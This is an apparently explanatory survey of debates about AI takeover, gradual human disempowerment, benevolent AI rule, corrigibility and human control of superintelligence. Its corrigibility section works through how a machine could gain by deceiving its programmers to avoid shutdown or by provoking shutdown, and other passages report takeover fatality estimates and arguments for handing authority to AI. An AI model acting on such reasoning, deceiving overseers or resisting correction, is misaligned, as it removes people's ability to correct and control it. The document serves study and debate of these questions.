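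In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI takes over, there is an 85% chance that it has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives an 80% chance that a small motive is enough, so the chance of both is roughly 70%. A small motive might fail because the AI is impatient, because several AIs are racing each other, or because the AI never acts on such a low priority. After allowing for stronger motives too, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction from industrial growth at 15%. AIs that want to kill people add another 4% and the takeover itself adds about 5%, for a total of around 25%. Counting wars and disasters that leave survivors, Greenblatt estimates that about half of humanity dies on average.

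Greenblatt describes these as low-effort notes, and an earlier version of the estimate put the chance of extinction at one in three. The result depends mostly on the 85% figure. One reader who accepts the reasoning puts the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would make extinction the likely outcome.

Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system does not by itself prove that people would survive. Christiano is right that weak motives matter when sparing people takes few resources, and that MIRI therefore can't be nearly certain of extinction without being nearly certain that training leaves no trace of concern for people. Nobody has the evidence to justify that certainty. A conflict between powerful AI systems is more worrying, and Christiano himself considers it the most likely way for everyone to be killed. In such a conflict, a month's delay to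 spare people could make one system lose the war, even though the delay would hardly matter to the machines as a whole.

People who survived this way might have very little. Greenblatt points out that an AI only slightly motivated to keep people alive could boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter, or keep them only as uploads for about a trillionth of its resources. The AI might also keep people alive for trade, in case it met aliens who would reward it for doing so, and Soares finds it plausible that it would sell them stored copies of human minds. People might therefore keep their lives, or something like them, and perhaps the Earth, but they would lose the rest of the universe and any say in how they were treated. They also couldn't reverse this loss, because an AI that had just taken over would hardly let them build a rival.

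### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any machine seizing it. In this scenario, AI improves step by step and each system does roughly what its owner asks, but people still end up unable to influence what happens to them.

The argument starts with two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, so there is a reason to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

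In the economy, people are both the workers and the customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to labour. If AI does the work, that money stops going to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't. Students stop learning skills that AI may soon have, which gives employers even less reason to hire people. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, so good pay during the transition wouldn't show that workers were safe.

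Culture has depended on people in a different way, because ideas and customs needed people to hold them and pass them on. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can already write stories and hold conversations, and they may come to produce, spread and consume most culture. An ideology that was ruinous for people could then survive without them. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it lasted partly because models can easily reproduce it.

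Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army and police. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and citizens can revolt. A state that taxed AI companies and relied on AI for administration, surveillance and weapons would have less to fear from either refusal or revolt. The closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on revenue from a resource such as oil. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, makes this comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. These two countries are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, where people may be comfortable but have less and less influence. The paper urges governments to pass the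 tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Norway offers some support for acting early, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to resist. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state replaces the lost wages with a basic income. People can now buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If they ask that government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they see and hear. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible. In their view it could end in absolute disempowerment, where people can't meet even their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, so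 survival isn't guaranteed on this route either.

### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most damaging criticism, that people would still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition between workers that anyone can copy could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest. Most people own little capital, so power would become extremely concentrated, but some people would still have it. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. The post therefore considers the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, about ten times less likely than extreme concentration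 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Ownership is a weaker protection than this suggests if some wealth has no human owner. Kulveit and colleagues mention that some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Suppose such systems start with 10% of all wealth and reinvest all their returns, so their wealth grows by 10% a year, while people spend part of their returns and their wealth grows by 5%. After about 47 years, people are ten times as rich, but the AI systems own half of all wealth. These growth rates are invented, and a government could stop the process with a tax, but voters whose wealth had grown tenfold might see no need for one.

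Owners might also keep their shares but lose the ability to direct what they own. Most AI systems will probably work for companies and ministries, and an organisation can go on pursuing growth or security after the people in it have stopped making the decisions. An executive who slowed down to regain control would risk losing to competitors. This is a reasonable answer to the criticism for ordinary shareholders, but it is less convincing for a president or the founder of an AI company, who can give orders and has strong reasons to keep that power.

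The same post sketches a version it presents as more plausible, in which people choose their own decline. Companies sell AI that flatters its users, users prefer it to AI that tells them unwelcome truths, and those who object use less AI and fall behind. There is a little evidence about the first part. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make judgments that weren't really theirs or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Some users had the AI write series of romantic messages, sent them word for word, and later expressed regret with remarks like "it wasn't me".

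Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. Such conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. These findings fit the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people may welcome what weakens them. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both that paper and this study. However, the study measures what happens to individuals in single conversations, and a person can get bad relationship advice without anyone losing influence over the state.

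The sociological objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual decline contain only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies also produce strikes, political movements and panics, and they react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour of failure can bring down a financially sound bank. The expectation of superintelligence could likewise cause upheaval, which Jedlička calls a social singularity, before any superintelligence exists.

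This is a fair criticism of the smooth decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it makes the outcome less predictable, but not safe. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers change sides, so both become less effective as automation spreads. Resistance would be most likely to succeed early, when the harm was still hard to see.

People in such a world could keep a great deal, including income, entertainment, legal rights and the vote, but none of it would give them real influence. Whether they could regain that influence depends on when they tried. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for watching whether people can take a task back in practice, since a right to do so is worth little if nobody remembers how to do the work. A hospital's managers may be free to switch off the AI that runs its wards and still not dare to.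 Backup systems, staff who keep up their skills and rehearsed changeover procedures would make it easier to take tasks back, but they cost money, and the competition that drives automation would also put pressure on firms to cut them.

### Rule by a benevolent AI

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also disputes the assumption that losing control would be bad. It argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in all three respects. The post compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old, and warns that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

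In a January 2026 essay, the economist Jakub Growiec argues that for a superintelligence in charge of the world to produce a good result, it would have to aim at humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. Nobody can write this down in advance, because people don't yet know what future technology will make possible or what they would want from it. Growiec thinks every existing doctrine, from Christianity to utilitarianism, is at best a rough model that leads to paradoxes when people apply it rigidly. The superintelligence would have to keep improving its understanding of what people want, without ever seeking more power for itself as a means to its goals.

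It would also have to decide whose wishes count. Growiec describes how people's moral concern widened from bands of about thirty hunter-gatherers to villages, nations and, at least in principle, all of humanity. It widened most in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when economic growth relied on skilled workers. If people included one another because they needed one another's work, that concern could narrow again once AI did the work. Kulveit and colleagues have the same worry about the state.

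Growiec doubts that benevolent rule is possible even in principle. Growiec thinks people generally try to maximise control over their surroundings, so humanity will always want to control its own future. A ruler nobody could overrule would then violate the wishes it was supposed to carry out. Growiec can't imagine a concrete path to a good future under such a ruler and suspects that even a bloodless version would be dystopian, but admits to having no proof.

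Growiec's evidence that people want control reveals little about what they want for its own sake. The evidence is that people try to survive, gather resources, use them efficiently and discover new things, but as Growiec says, these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who seeks control to be safe and healthy may not miss it once a machine provides safety and health.

But airline passengers can choose another airline next time, and voters can dismiss a government. The better objection to benevolent rule is that it removes this remedy. If the machine had misjudged what people want, or if its goals changed after a century, nobody could correct it. Under a benevolent ruler, people would keep their health, safety and wealth, and probably a wide choice of how to live. They would lose the final decision about everything, and possibly their sense of purpose. They couldn't take power back by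 force. The ruler might return power if it concluded that people would want that on reflection, but they would then hold it only as long as the ruler agreed.

### Merging with machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to avoid being ruled by machines by becoming partly machine. He forecasts that microscopic devices in the brain will connect it to computers during the 2030s, and that by 2045 the combination will have made human intelligence about a million times greater. Growiec also mentions such hybrids and asks whether their wishes should count as part of humanity's.

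If a merged mind is a million times more capable than the brain it started from, nearly all of its thinking happens in the added part. The person stays in control only if that part shares the person's aims, so merging doesn't get rid of the alignment problem. Merging may also fail to let people keep up with machines. Growiec argues that the human brain limits the pace of progress as long as it is involved, which would give purely artificial minds an advantage over hybrids.

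People who merged with machines could keep their memories and much of their personality, but they would depend on whoever designs and updates the added part, unless they could do that themselves. In the first years, a user who disliked the result could switch the devices off. After a few decades of thinking mostly with the devices, a user who switched them off would lose most of their mind.

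## The case for a superintelligence that people control

If a superintelligence ruled and people could not overrule it, they could not correct its mistakes, even if it were benevolent. Many people therefore want a superintelligence that stays under human control, but they mean at least four different things by control. The superintelligence could be a tool that can only do certain things, a servant that follows instructions, a guardian that acts on fixed values, or a system that works out what people would want if they knew more.

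| | Who decides? | What can change its goals? | Can people undo a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | The people using it | Its makers, by rebuilding it | Yes, through ordinary politics |
| **Servant** | Whoever has authority over it | A new instruction | Yes, if those in authority agree |
| **Guardian** | The machine, using values its makers chose | Only what its makers provided for | Only where its makers provided for it |
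| **Extrapolator** | The machine, using its estimate of people's deeper wishes | A change in that estimate | Only if the machine concludes that they would want to |

If control means being able to direct, limit or correct a machine, people fully control only the tool and the servant. The makers of a guardian control it only once, when they choose its values. People influence an extrapolator by what they are like, and their instructions count only as evidence.

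### Tools and servants

The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes the best-known case for tools. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) describes the dangerous kind of AI as one that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A tool may have one or two of these but not all three. For example, a program might design drugs better than any chemist but be unable to do anything else. Aguirre wants governments to enforce the limit by capping the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and by making them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three. Such a tool isn't strictly a superintelligence, because a superintelligence outdoes people in virtually every domain. Aguirre doesn't want anyone to build a superintelligence on the present path.

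A servant can be as general and capable as its makers like, provided it is corrigible, meaning willing to be corrected, changed or switched off by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
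- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or builds other machines.

A machine that has reason to stop people from switching it off, like the ball-moving AI in MIRI's example, won't naturally obey in this way. The obvious remedy is to reward it for shutting down when someone presses a button, but the size of the reward has to be chosen carefully. Suppose the machine expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. By deceiving them, it could reduce that chance to 10%, but it would then achieve only 99 units if it kept running. If shutting down earns it nothing, honesty is worth 50 units on average and deception is worth 0.9 × 99 = 89.1, so it deceives them.

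A reward of 200 creates the opposite problem: the machine misbehaves to get itself switched off. Honesty is now worth 150, but the machine could use one unit to alarm its programmers, which raises the chance that they switch it off to 90%. That is worth 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 200 = 189.9. With a reward of exactly 100, honesty is worth 100, while preventing the shutdown is worth 99.1 and provoking it is worth 99.9, so the machine does best by being honest.

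These numbers are invented, but Soares and colleagues prove that a low enough reward makes the first trick worthwhile and a high enough one the second. Even with the balanced reward, a machine that does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button has no reason to mend it if it breaks. None of the proposals in the paper meets every requirement, which leaves the problem "wide-open". This difficulty doesn't settle whether people should want a corrigible superintelligence.

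### Guardians

A guardian acts on the values its makers gave it, whatever anyone tells it afterwards. Its attraction is that a future dictator can't turn it to other purposes. It is the closest of the four to the benevolent ruler, and some people who build AI expect something like it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who saw no option after superintelligence except rule by a hopefully benevolent machine. The employee didn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying.

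The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited guardian in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny…?* The nanny would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a large force of robots. It would work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and would stop anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals or quickly making itself more intelligent.

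Goertzel considers a nanny that prevents a singularity forever and one that only delays it. The temporary version would have to give up control within 200 years. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals. These provisions make it much less rigid than a pure guardian. But the nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, so people wouldn't regain control when its term ended.

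### Coherent extrapolated volition

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses this case to separate Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from Fred's volition, which is to have the box with the diamond. An obedient servant would hand over the empty box. (A good one would mention the diamond first.)

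An extrapolator would apply the same idea to all of humanity and act on our coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Yudkowsky defines this as what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up farther together and were more the people we wished we were. The last condition concerns motives. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill, but says he is protecting other people. If Fred would be horrified by the plan once his hatred had faded, then killing Steve isn't part of his volition.

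Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. "Spread" means that the result is unpredictable, "muddle" means that the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. All three should weaken the machine's permission to act, and they should weaken its permission to make a change much faster than its permission to prevent one. Yudkowsky's example is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The machine shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

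Agreement between people matters too, but so does how strongly and clearly they hold their preferences. A weak, confused preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Where people's future choices are unpredictable, the machine should leave the options open and wait. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut itself down.

The post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. Learning more gives people new concerns as well as helping them get what they already want. After enough extrapolation, the machine might serve the wishes of somebody the hunter-gatherer wouldn't recognise. Yudkowsky's rule about distance limits the damage, because wishes that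 remote would mostly act as vetoes, but the machine itself measures the distance. Yudkowsky's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends CEV only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated targets.

### A life without risk

Suppose that after a series of disasters most people ask for a life without risk. Sixty years later they have one, and nobody drives a car, climbs a mountain or sails alone. Their grandchildren find this stifling and want risk back. Whether they can have it depends on the kind of superintelligence they live with.

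If the superintelligence is a tool, people used it to produce safer designs and forecast accidents, but they passed the laws against climbing themselves. Their grandchildren can repeal those laws, and the tool won't prevent it. They may lose a few elections first, and they will have to learn to climb from old books.

With a servant, the ban is a standing order. If the servant answers to an elected government, the grandchildren again have to win an election. If it answers to a company or a small committee, they have to persuade the people in charge. The case is harder if the grandparents ordered the servant never to accept an instruction that brings risk back. A corrigible machine has to let its programmers alter it, which suggests that it should obey the grandchildren, but it also has to preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, which suggests that it should refuse. The four requirements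 don't settle which comes first, so anyone who built such a servant would have to decide in advance whether one generation may bind the next.

A guardian whose fixed value is safety would treat the grandchildren's campaign as another hazard. A guardian whose fixed value is freedom would let them climb, but it would also have refused their grandparents' request for a ban. Goertzel's nanny falls between the two. It would lift the ban if a strong majority opposed it, but if only 40% did, the grandchildren might have to wait another 140 years for the nanny's term to end. They might still be alive by then, because the nanny is supposed to abolish involuntary death, but a more intelligent AI would take over the decision about the mountains.

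An extrapolator would question the original request, because the grandparents were frightened when they made it and might not have wanted a ban if they had known what sixty years of it would be like. A permanent ban would also need very wide agreement under Yudkowsky's rules, because it pushes everyone into one narrow kind of future. So the machine would probably prevent accidents that nobody chose to risk and leave the mountains open, and the grandchildren would have no ban to undo. But if it misjudged people and imposed the ban, the grandchildren couldn't overrule it. Their wishes might not even count directly, because Yudkowsky's later summary refers to the wishes of "currently existing humans". If that means people alive when the machine starts, the grandchildren's wishes matter only as far as their grandparents would have wanted them to.

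The objection that a controlled superintelligence would make the world static therefore applies most to the guardian and least to the tool. How much it applies to a servant depends on who gives the orders. An extrapolator could be the most flexible of all or as rigid as a guardian, depending on how well it understands people.

### The argument for keeping control

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, calls the goal "humanist superintelligence". *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes it as a "subordinate, controllable AI" that concentrates on particular fields and has real limits on its autonomy. In the table's terms, it is a very powerful tool. The main argument for it is that people can have nearly all the benefits without building anything able to take over. Suleyman's example is a medical system that correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult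 published cases, while human doctors, working without textbooks, search engines or colleagues, managed about 20% at best. Such a system can save lives without making decisions about how to run a hospital or a country.

Suleyman also hopes such limits will leave room "for us to keep improving, engaging and trying, as we always have". So the case for control includes a partial answer to the worry about meaning, at least for limited machines.

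In the essay, Suleyman admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could contain and align a machine that keeps improving itself, which they would have to do constantly and for ever. He also accepts that less careful developers may move faster, which was Vinge's reason for doubting such restrictions.

Aguirre's case is more about who owns the future. A superhuman general AI would be "a second species of intelligence on Earth alongside ours", and even if it treated people well, the future would belong to it. But Aguirre doesn't rule out such machines permanently. Once people know how to build more independent systems safely, they may eventually choose to build ones that act like "wise and powerful benefactors". Aguirre wants humanity as a whole to make that choice deliberately, rather than let it be settled by default in a race between companies and countries.

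The argument for human control is strongest when it doesn't assume that people are wise. Foolish people will make mistakes and need a way to correct them. If they keep control of a machine, they can still set it free later, but once they set it free they probably can't take control back. Keeping control therefore makes sense even for someone who thinks machines will one day govern better than humans, as long as waiting doesn't do too much harm.

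The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the political case for human control of AI to a committee of senior members of parliament on 30 November 2026. "Humans must always retain control over AI systems", Burnham said, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. A letter from the UK's AI Security Institute prompted Burnham to speak then. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

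Burnham asked other countries to agree on four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should serve purposes like science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

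The first guardrail is compatible with a tool or a servant, and it rules out a guardian that nobody can interrupt. It is less clear that it would prevent people from giving up control voluntarily. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay, describes a hypothetical chief executive whose AI adviser keeps giving good advice until the executive's job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". The machine is still formally a servant, because the executive could say no, but in practice it is hard to tell apart from a guardian.

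### The dispute of November 2026

Five days before Burnham spoke, the AI companies began arguing publicly about how much control people should keep. Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), published by Axios, cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions who said some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often spoken in favour of human control and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

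Mills says that Amodei and others argue that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in charge. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. The comparison has some force. According to the World Health Organization, about 1.2 million people die on the roads every year. If machines could prevent nine tenths of those deaths, each year of delay would mean more than a million unnecessary deaths.

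Rival executives objected to any handover but did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said "I want people to have the agency over the future".

Amodei answered on the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote in a post that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views about letting it complete tasks like driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He also thought it might make sense to limit how autonomously AI builds the next AI. He accused his rivals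 of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Suleyman agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks. Most of the remarks Axios listed are compatible with the post. In February he said that in safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but he was talking about tasks. He had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. A passage in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with the post. It describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward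 in people. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, even if the AI derives its standards from human values.

The line between tasks and governance is useful but blurry. If you let a machine drive your car, you are delegating a task and can take back the wheel. Statistics about road deaths support that choice, but they also support forbidding everyone else to drive, which is governance. A population could eliminate risk from life through a series of such decisions, each of them sensible.

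Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks that many people in AI expect machines to take over running society but don't want them to. In a Harvard lecture, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he said this consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If he is right, the executives disagree less than their statements suggest about what would be good, and more about what anyone can still prevent.

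OpenAI then made a more specific proposal. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the day of Burnham's speech, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Their reason is that even if an AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

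The proposal is more than a slogan, and it takes into account that alignment and control can exist without each other. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

### Whether permanent control would be servitude

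In another version of his essay, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Suleyman writes that AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". If a superintelligence turned out to be conscious and to have interests of its own, people would be treating it in a way that everyone would call slavery if it were human. It would have to work without pay, it couldn't leave, and its owners could rewrite its mind or switch it off whenever they liked.

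A LessWrong post sharing Suleyman's essay, *towards humanist superintelligence*, welcomes it as an honest attempt to think about the future but objects to the blanket statement that "humans matter more than AI". The post's writer worries that Suleyman will conclude that there are no valid ethical concerns about how people treat digital minds. That conclusion doesn't follow from the statement, since most people think humans matter more than dogs and still think it wrong to torture a dog.

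One answer is to avoid making such minds. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people should not build machines to which they would owe anything. Despite the harsh title, her point is that robots should be things people can own with a clear conscience. But developers do not know how to follow this advice, because there is no agreed test for consciousness and a company could create a conscious system without realising it. Running many copies would make the mistake worse, since a company with ten million copies of a model that had a 1% chance of being conscious would be taking a 1% chance of holding ten million conscious servants.

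The philosopher Steve Petersen defends servitude more directly in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), arguing that it can be permissible to design robots that want to serve. Such a robot isn't forced to do anything against its will, and it wouldn't exist without that design, so it is hard to say who has been wronged. The usual objection is that the same reasoning would allow people to engineer eager human servants. Petersen answers that few ethical theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the explanations they do offer don't apply to robots.

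Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, also philosophers, reject this in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They think an AI with a moral status like ours should be able to appreciate its own worth and explore values other than the ones its makers gave it. In their view, a cheerful servant that would sacrifice itself for its owner's trivial convenience has been designed to undervalue itself, and its cheerfulness is part of the problem. This seems right about extreme cases but is less persuasive about a machine that enjoys its work, has a good life by its own standards and would refuse to be destroyed for a whim. However, such a machine would not be fully corrigible, because a fully corrigible machine lets its programmers switch it off for any reason or none.

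The objection therefore applies most strongly to the servant, because people's power to rewrite it makes its position much like slavery. The same power makes the servant one of the easiest forms to use for correcting mistakes, such as giving the grandchildren their mountains back. A guardian escapes the objection almost completely because nobody gives it orders, though its makers did choose its values. A narrow tool may escape it too, if it is too simple to have interests. Yudkowsky thought "Really Powerful Optimization Process" was a more accurate name than "Artificial Intelligence" for the machine that would carry out CEV, and if it were only a process, there would be nobody to enslave.

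Defenders of control have a better answer if they don't claim that control should last forever. Governments sometimes quarantine people who have done nothing wrong, because they might be carrying a dangerous disease. Most people accept this if the danger is serious, the conditions are decent, and someone regularly checks whether the quarantine is still necessary. A superintelligence whose goals nobody can verify is far more dangerous than a person who might be infectious, so the same reasoning could justify strict control for a long time. It couldn't justify control after people had reliably verified that the machine's goals were harmless.

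People could release a superintelligence without letting it govern. No citizen has a right to rule everyone else, and people don't think of themselves as slaves because of it. A conscious superintelligence could have the right to refuse work, to keep its own values and not to be deleted, while the law still kept it out of government. But that law would be hard to enforce against something much more intelligent than the police.

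## The stagnation objection and the case for AI successors

Suppose people build a superintelligence that obeys them, and it ends disease, poverty and war. According to the stagnation objection, the result could still be a failure, because the world would be static, repetitive or meaningless. People who object in this way often run three claims together:

- Values and institutions would freeze. Whatever people believed when they gained control of the machine would last, because the machine could enforce it indefinitely.
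- Experience would become repetitive. Sooner or later people would have done everything worth doing.
- Human lives would lose their point. The machine would do everything better, so nothing would depend on what people did.

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. If a country's constitution can never be amended but guarantees free inquiry and leaves all the work to people, its institutions are frozen, but its scientists still make discoveries and its patients still need doctors. In a farming village where every year resembles the last, life is repetitive, but the villagers can change their rules, and their work feeds their children. In a city where machines do all the work, the residents might rewrite the laws every decade and hear a new kind of music every month, but nobody would be worse off if any one of them did nothing for a year, so their lives have no point if a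 life must be useful to have one.

The three can also cause one another, since a permanent government might ban the new music. But they need different evidence and different remedies. Regular elections, for example, might keep values from freezing without giving anyone useful work.

### The objection in fiction

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies food, music and conversation at the press of a button. They lecture each other on ideas they got from earlier lecturers, and they distrust anything a person has learned first-hand. All three claims are more or less true of this world, but its people die because the Machine breaks down and nobody understands it well enough to repair it, not because of anything the claims describe.

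Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is mainly about the loss of purpose. Robots called humanoids have orders to serve people and guard them from harm. They take over driving, cooking and carpentry because people might get hurt, and they operate on the brains of those who stay unhappy. People are left with nothing to do but sit with folded hands. The inventor can't stop the humanoids because he made their orders impossible to change. In the sequel, *The Humanoids*, they use drugs instead of surgery. AI students at MIT had to read that novel for many years, according to Goertzel's (2015) review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

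In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, published online in 2002, a computer that must protect and obey people gains complete control over matter. It makes everyone immortal and grants almost any wish. People can have experiences as varied as they like. But the main character, Caroline, has spent centuries competing with others to die in elaborate ways, because the computer always revives her and nothing else she does has consequences.

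The stories are not evidence that any of this would happen, because each author needed something to go wrong and chose the machine's instructions. If Williamson's humanoids had been instructed to protect freedom as well as safety, people would have kept their tools.

### Open-ended minds

Goertzel extends the worry about stagnation to intelligence itself, arguing that a machine built to keep maximising its original goals, whatever happens, is "not going to develop". He counts changes in interests as part of development, along with learning facts and getting better at a task. Children become interested in quite different things as they grow up, partly because of the people and problems they meet, and they couldn't have predicted these interests beforehand. A machine with a fixed goal might learn a great deal, but it would never develop new goals in this way.

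Goertzel prefers open-ended intelligence, a concept from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. They describe intelligence as a process in which many different agents learn to coordinate and form new, larger agents, without anyone setting a goal in advance. Their examples include slime moulds, beehives, brains and human societies. On this view, the goals that programmers give a young AI only help it develop early on, and Goertzel expects a very advanced AI to abandon them.

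He also thinks such minds would win a competition with goal-maximisers, because a system that can build any successor it can think of has more designs to choose from than one whose successors must share its goals and identity. This is only a limited challenge to the claim that almost any agent will protect its goals, since it concerns which systems would be left after a long struggle. A machine that cared about its goal would still have reason to protect it, even if such machines eventually lost.

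In *A World of Views* (2014), Veitas and Weinbaum apply the idea to a whole society. Their ideal society has many worldviews, held by people, machines, organisations and perhaps augmented animals. The worldviews would be modular, so their holders could replace one belief or habit without giving up the rest, and open, so they could deal with rivals and learn from them. Temporary coalitions, like those that write open-source software, would replace nation states. Machines would provide enough for everyone, so people would change things out of curiosity or ambition and have less need to react to danger.

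Veitas and Weinbaum argue that a society becomes fragile if it responds to every shock by restricting its members. They compare this to keeping an injured shoulder still, which helps at first, but if it continues after the injury has healed, the shoulder stiffens and becomes easier to injure again. Evolution copes with surprises without predicting them, through enormous numbers of experiments that each use few resources. Most fail, and later ones build on the few that succeed. Veitas and Weinbaum want society to move from control to this kind of experimentation.

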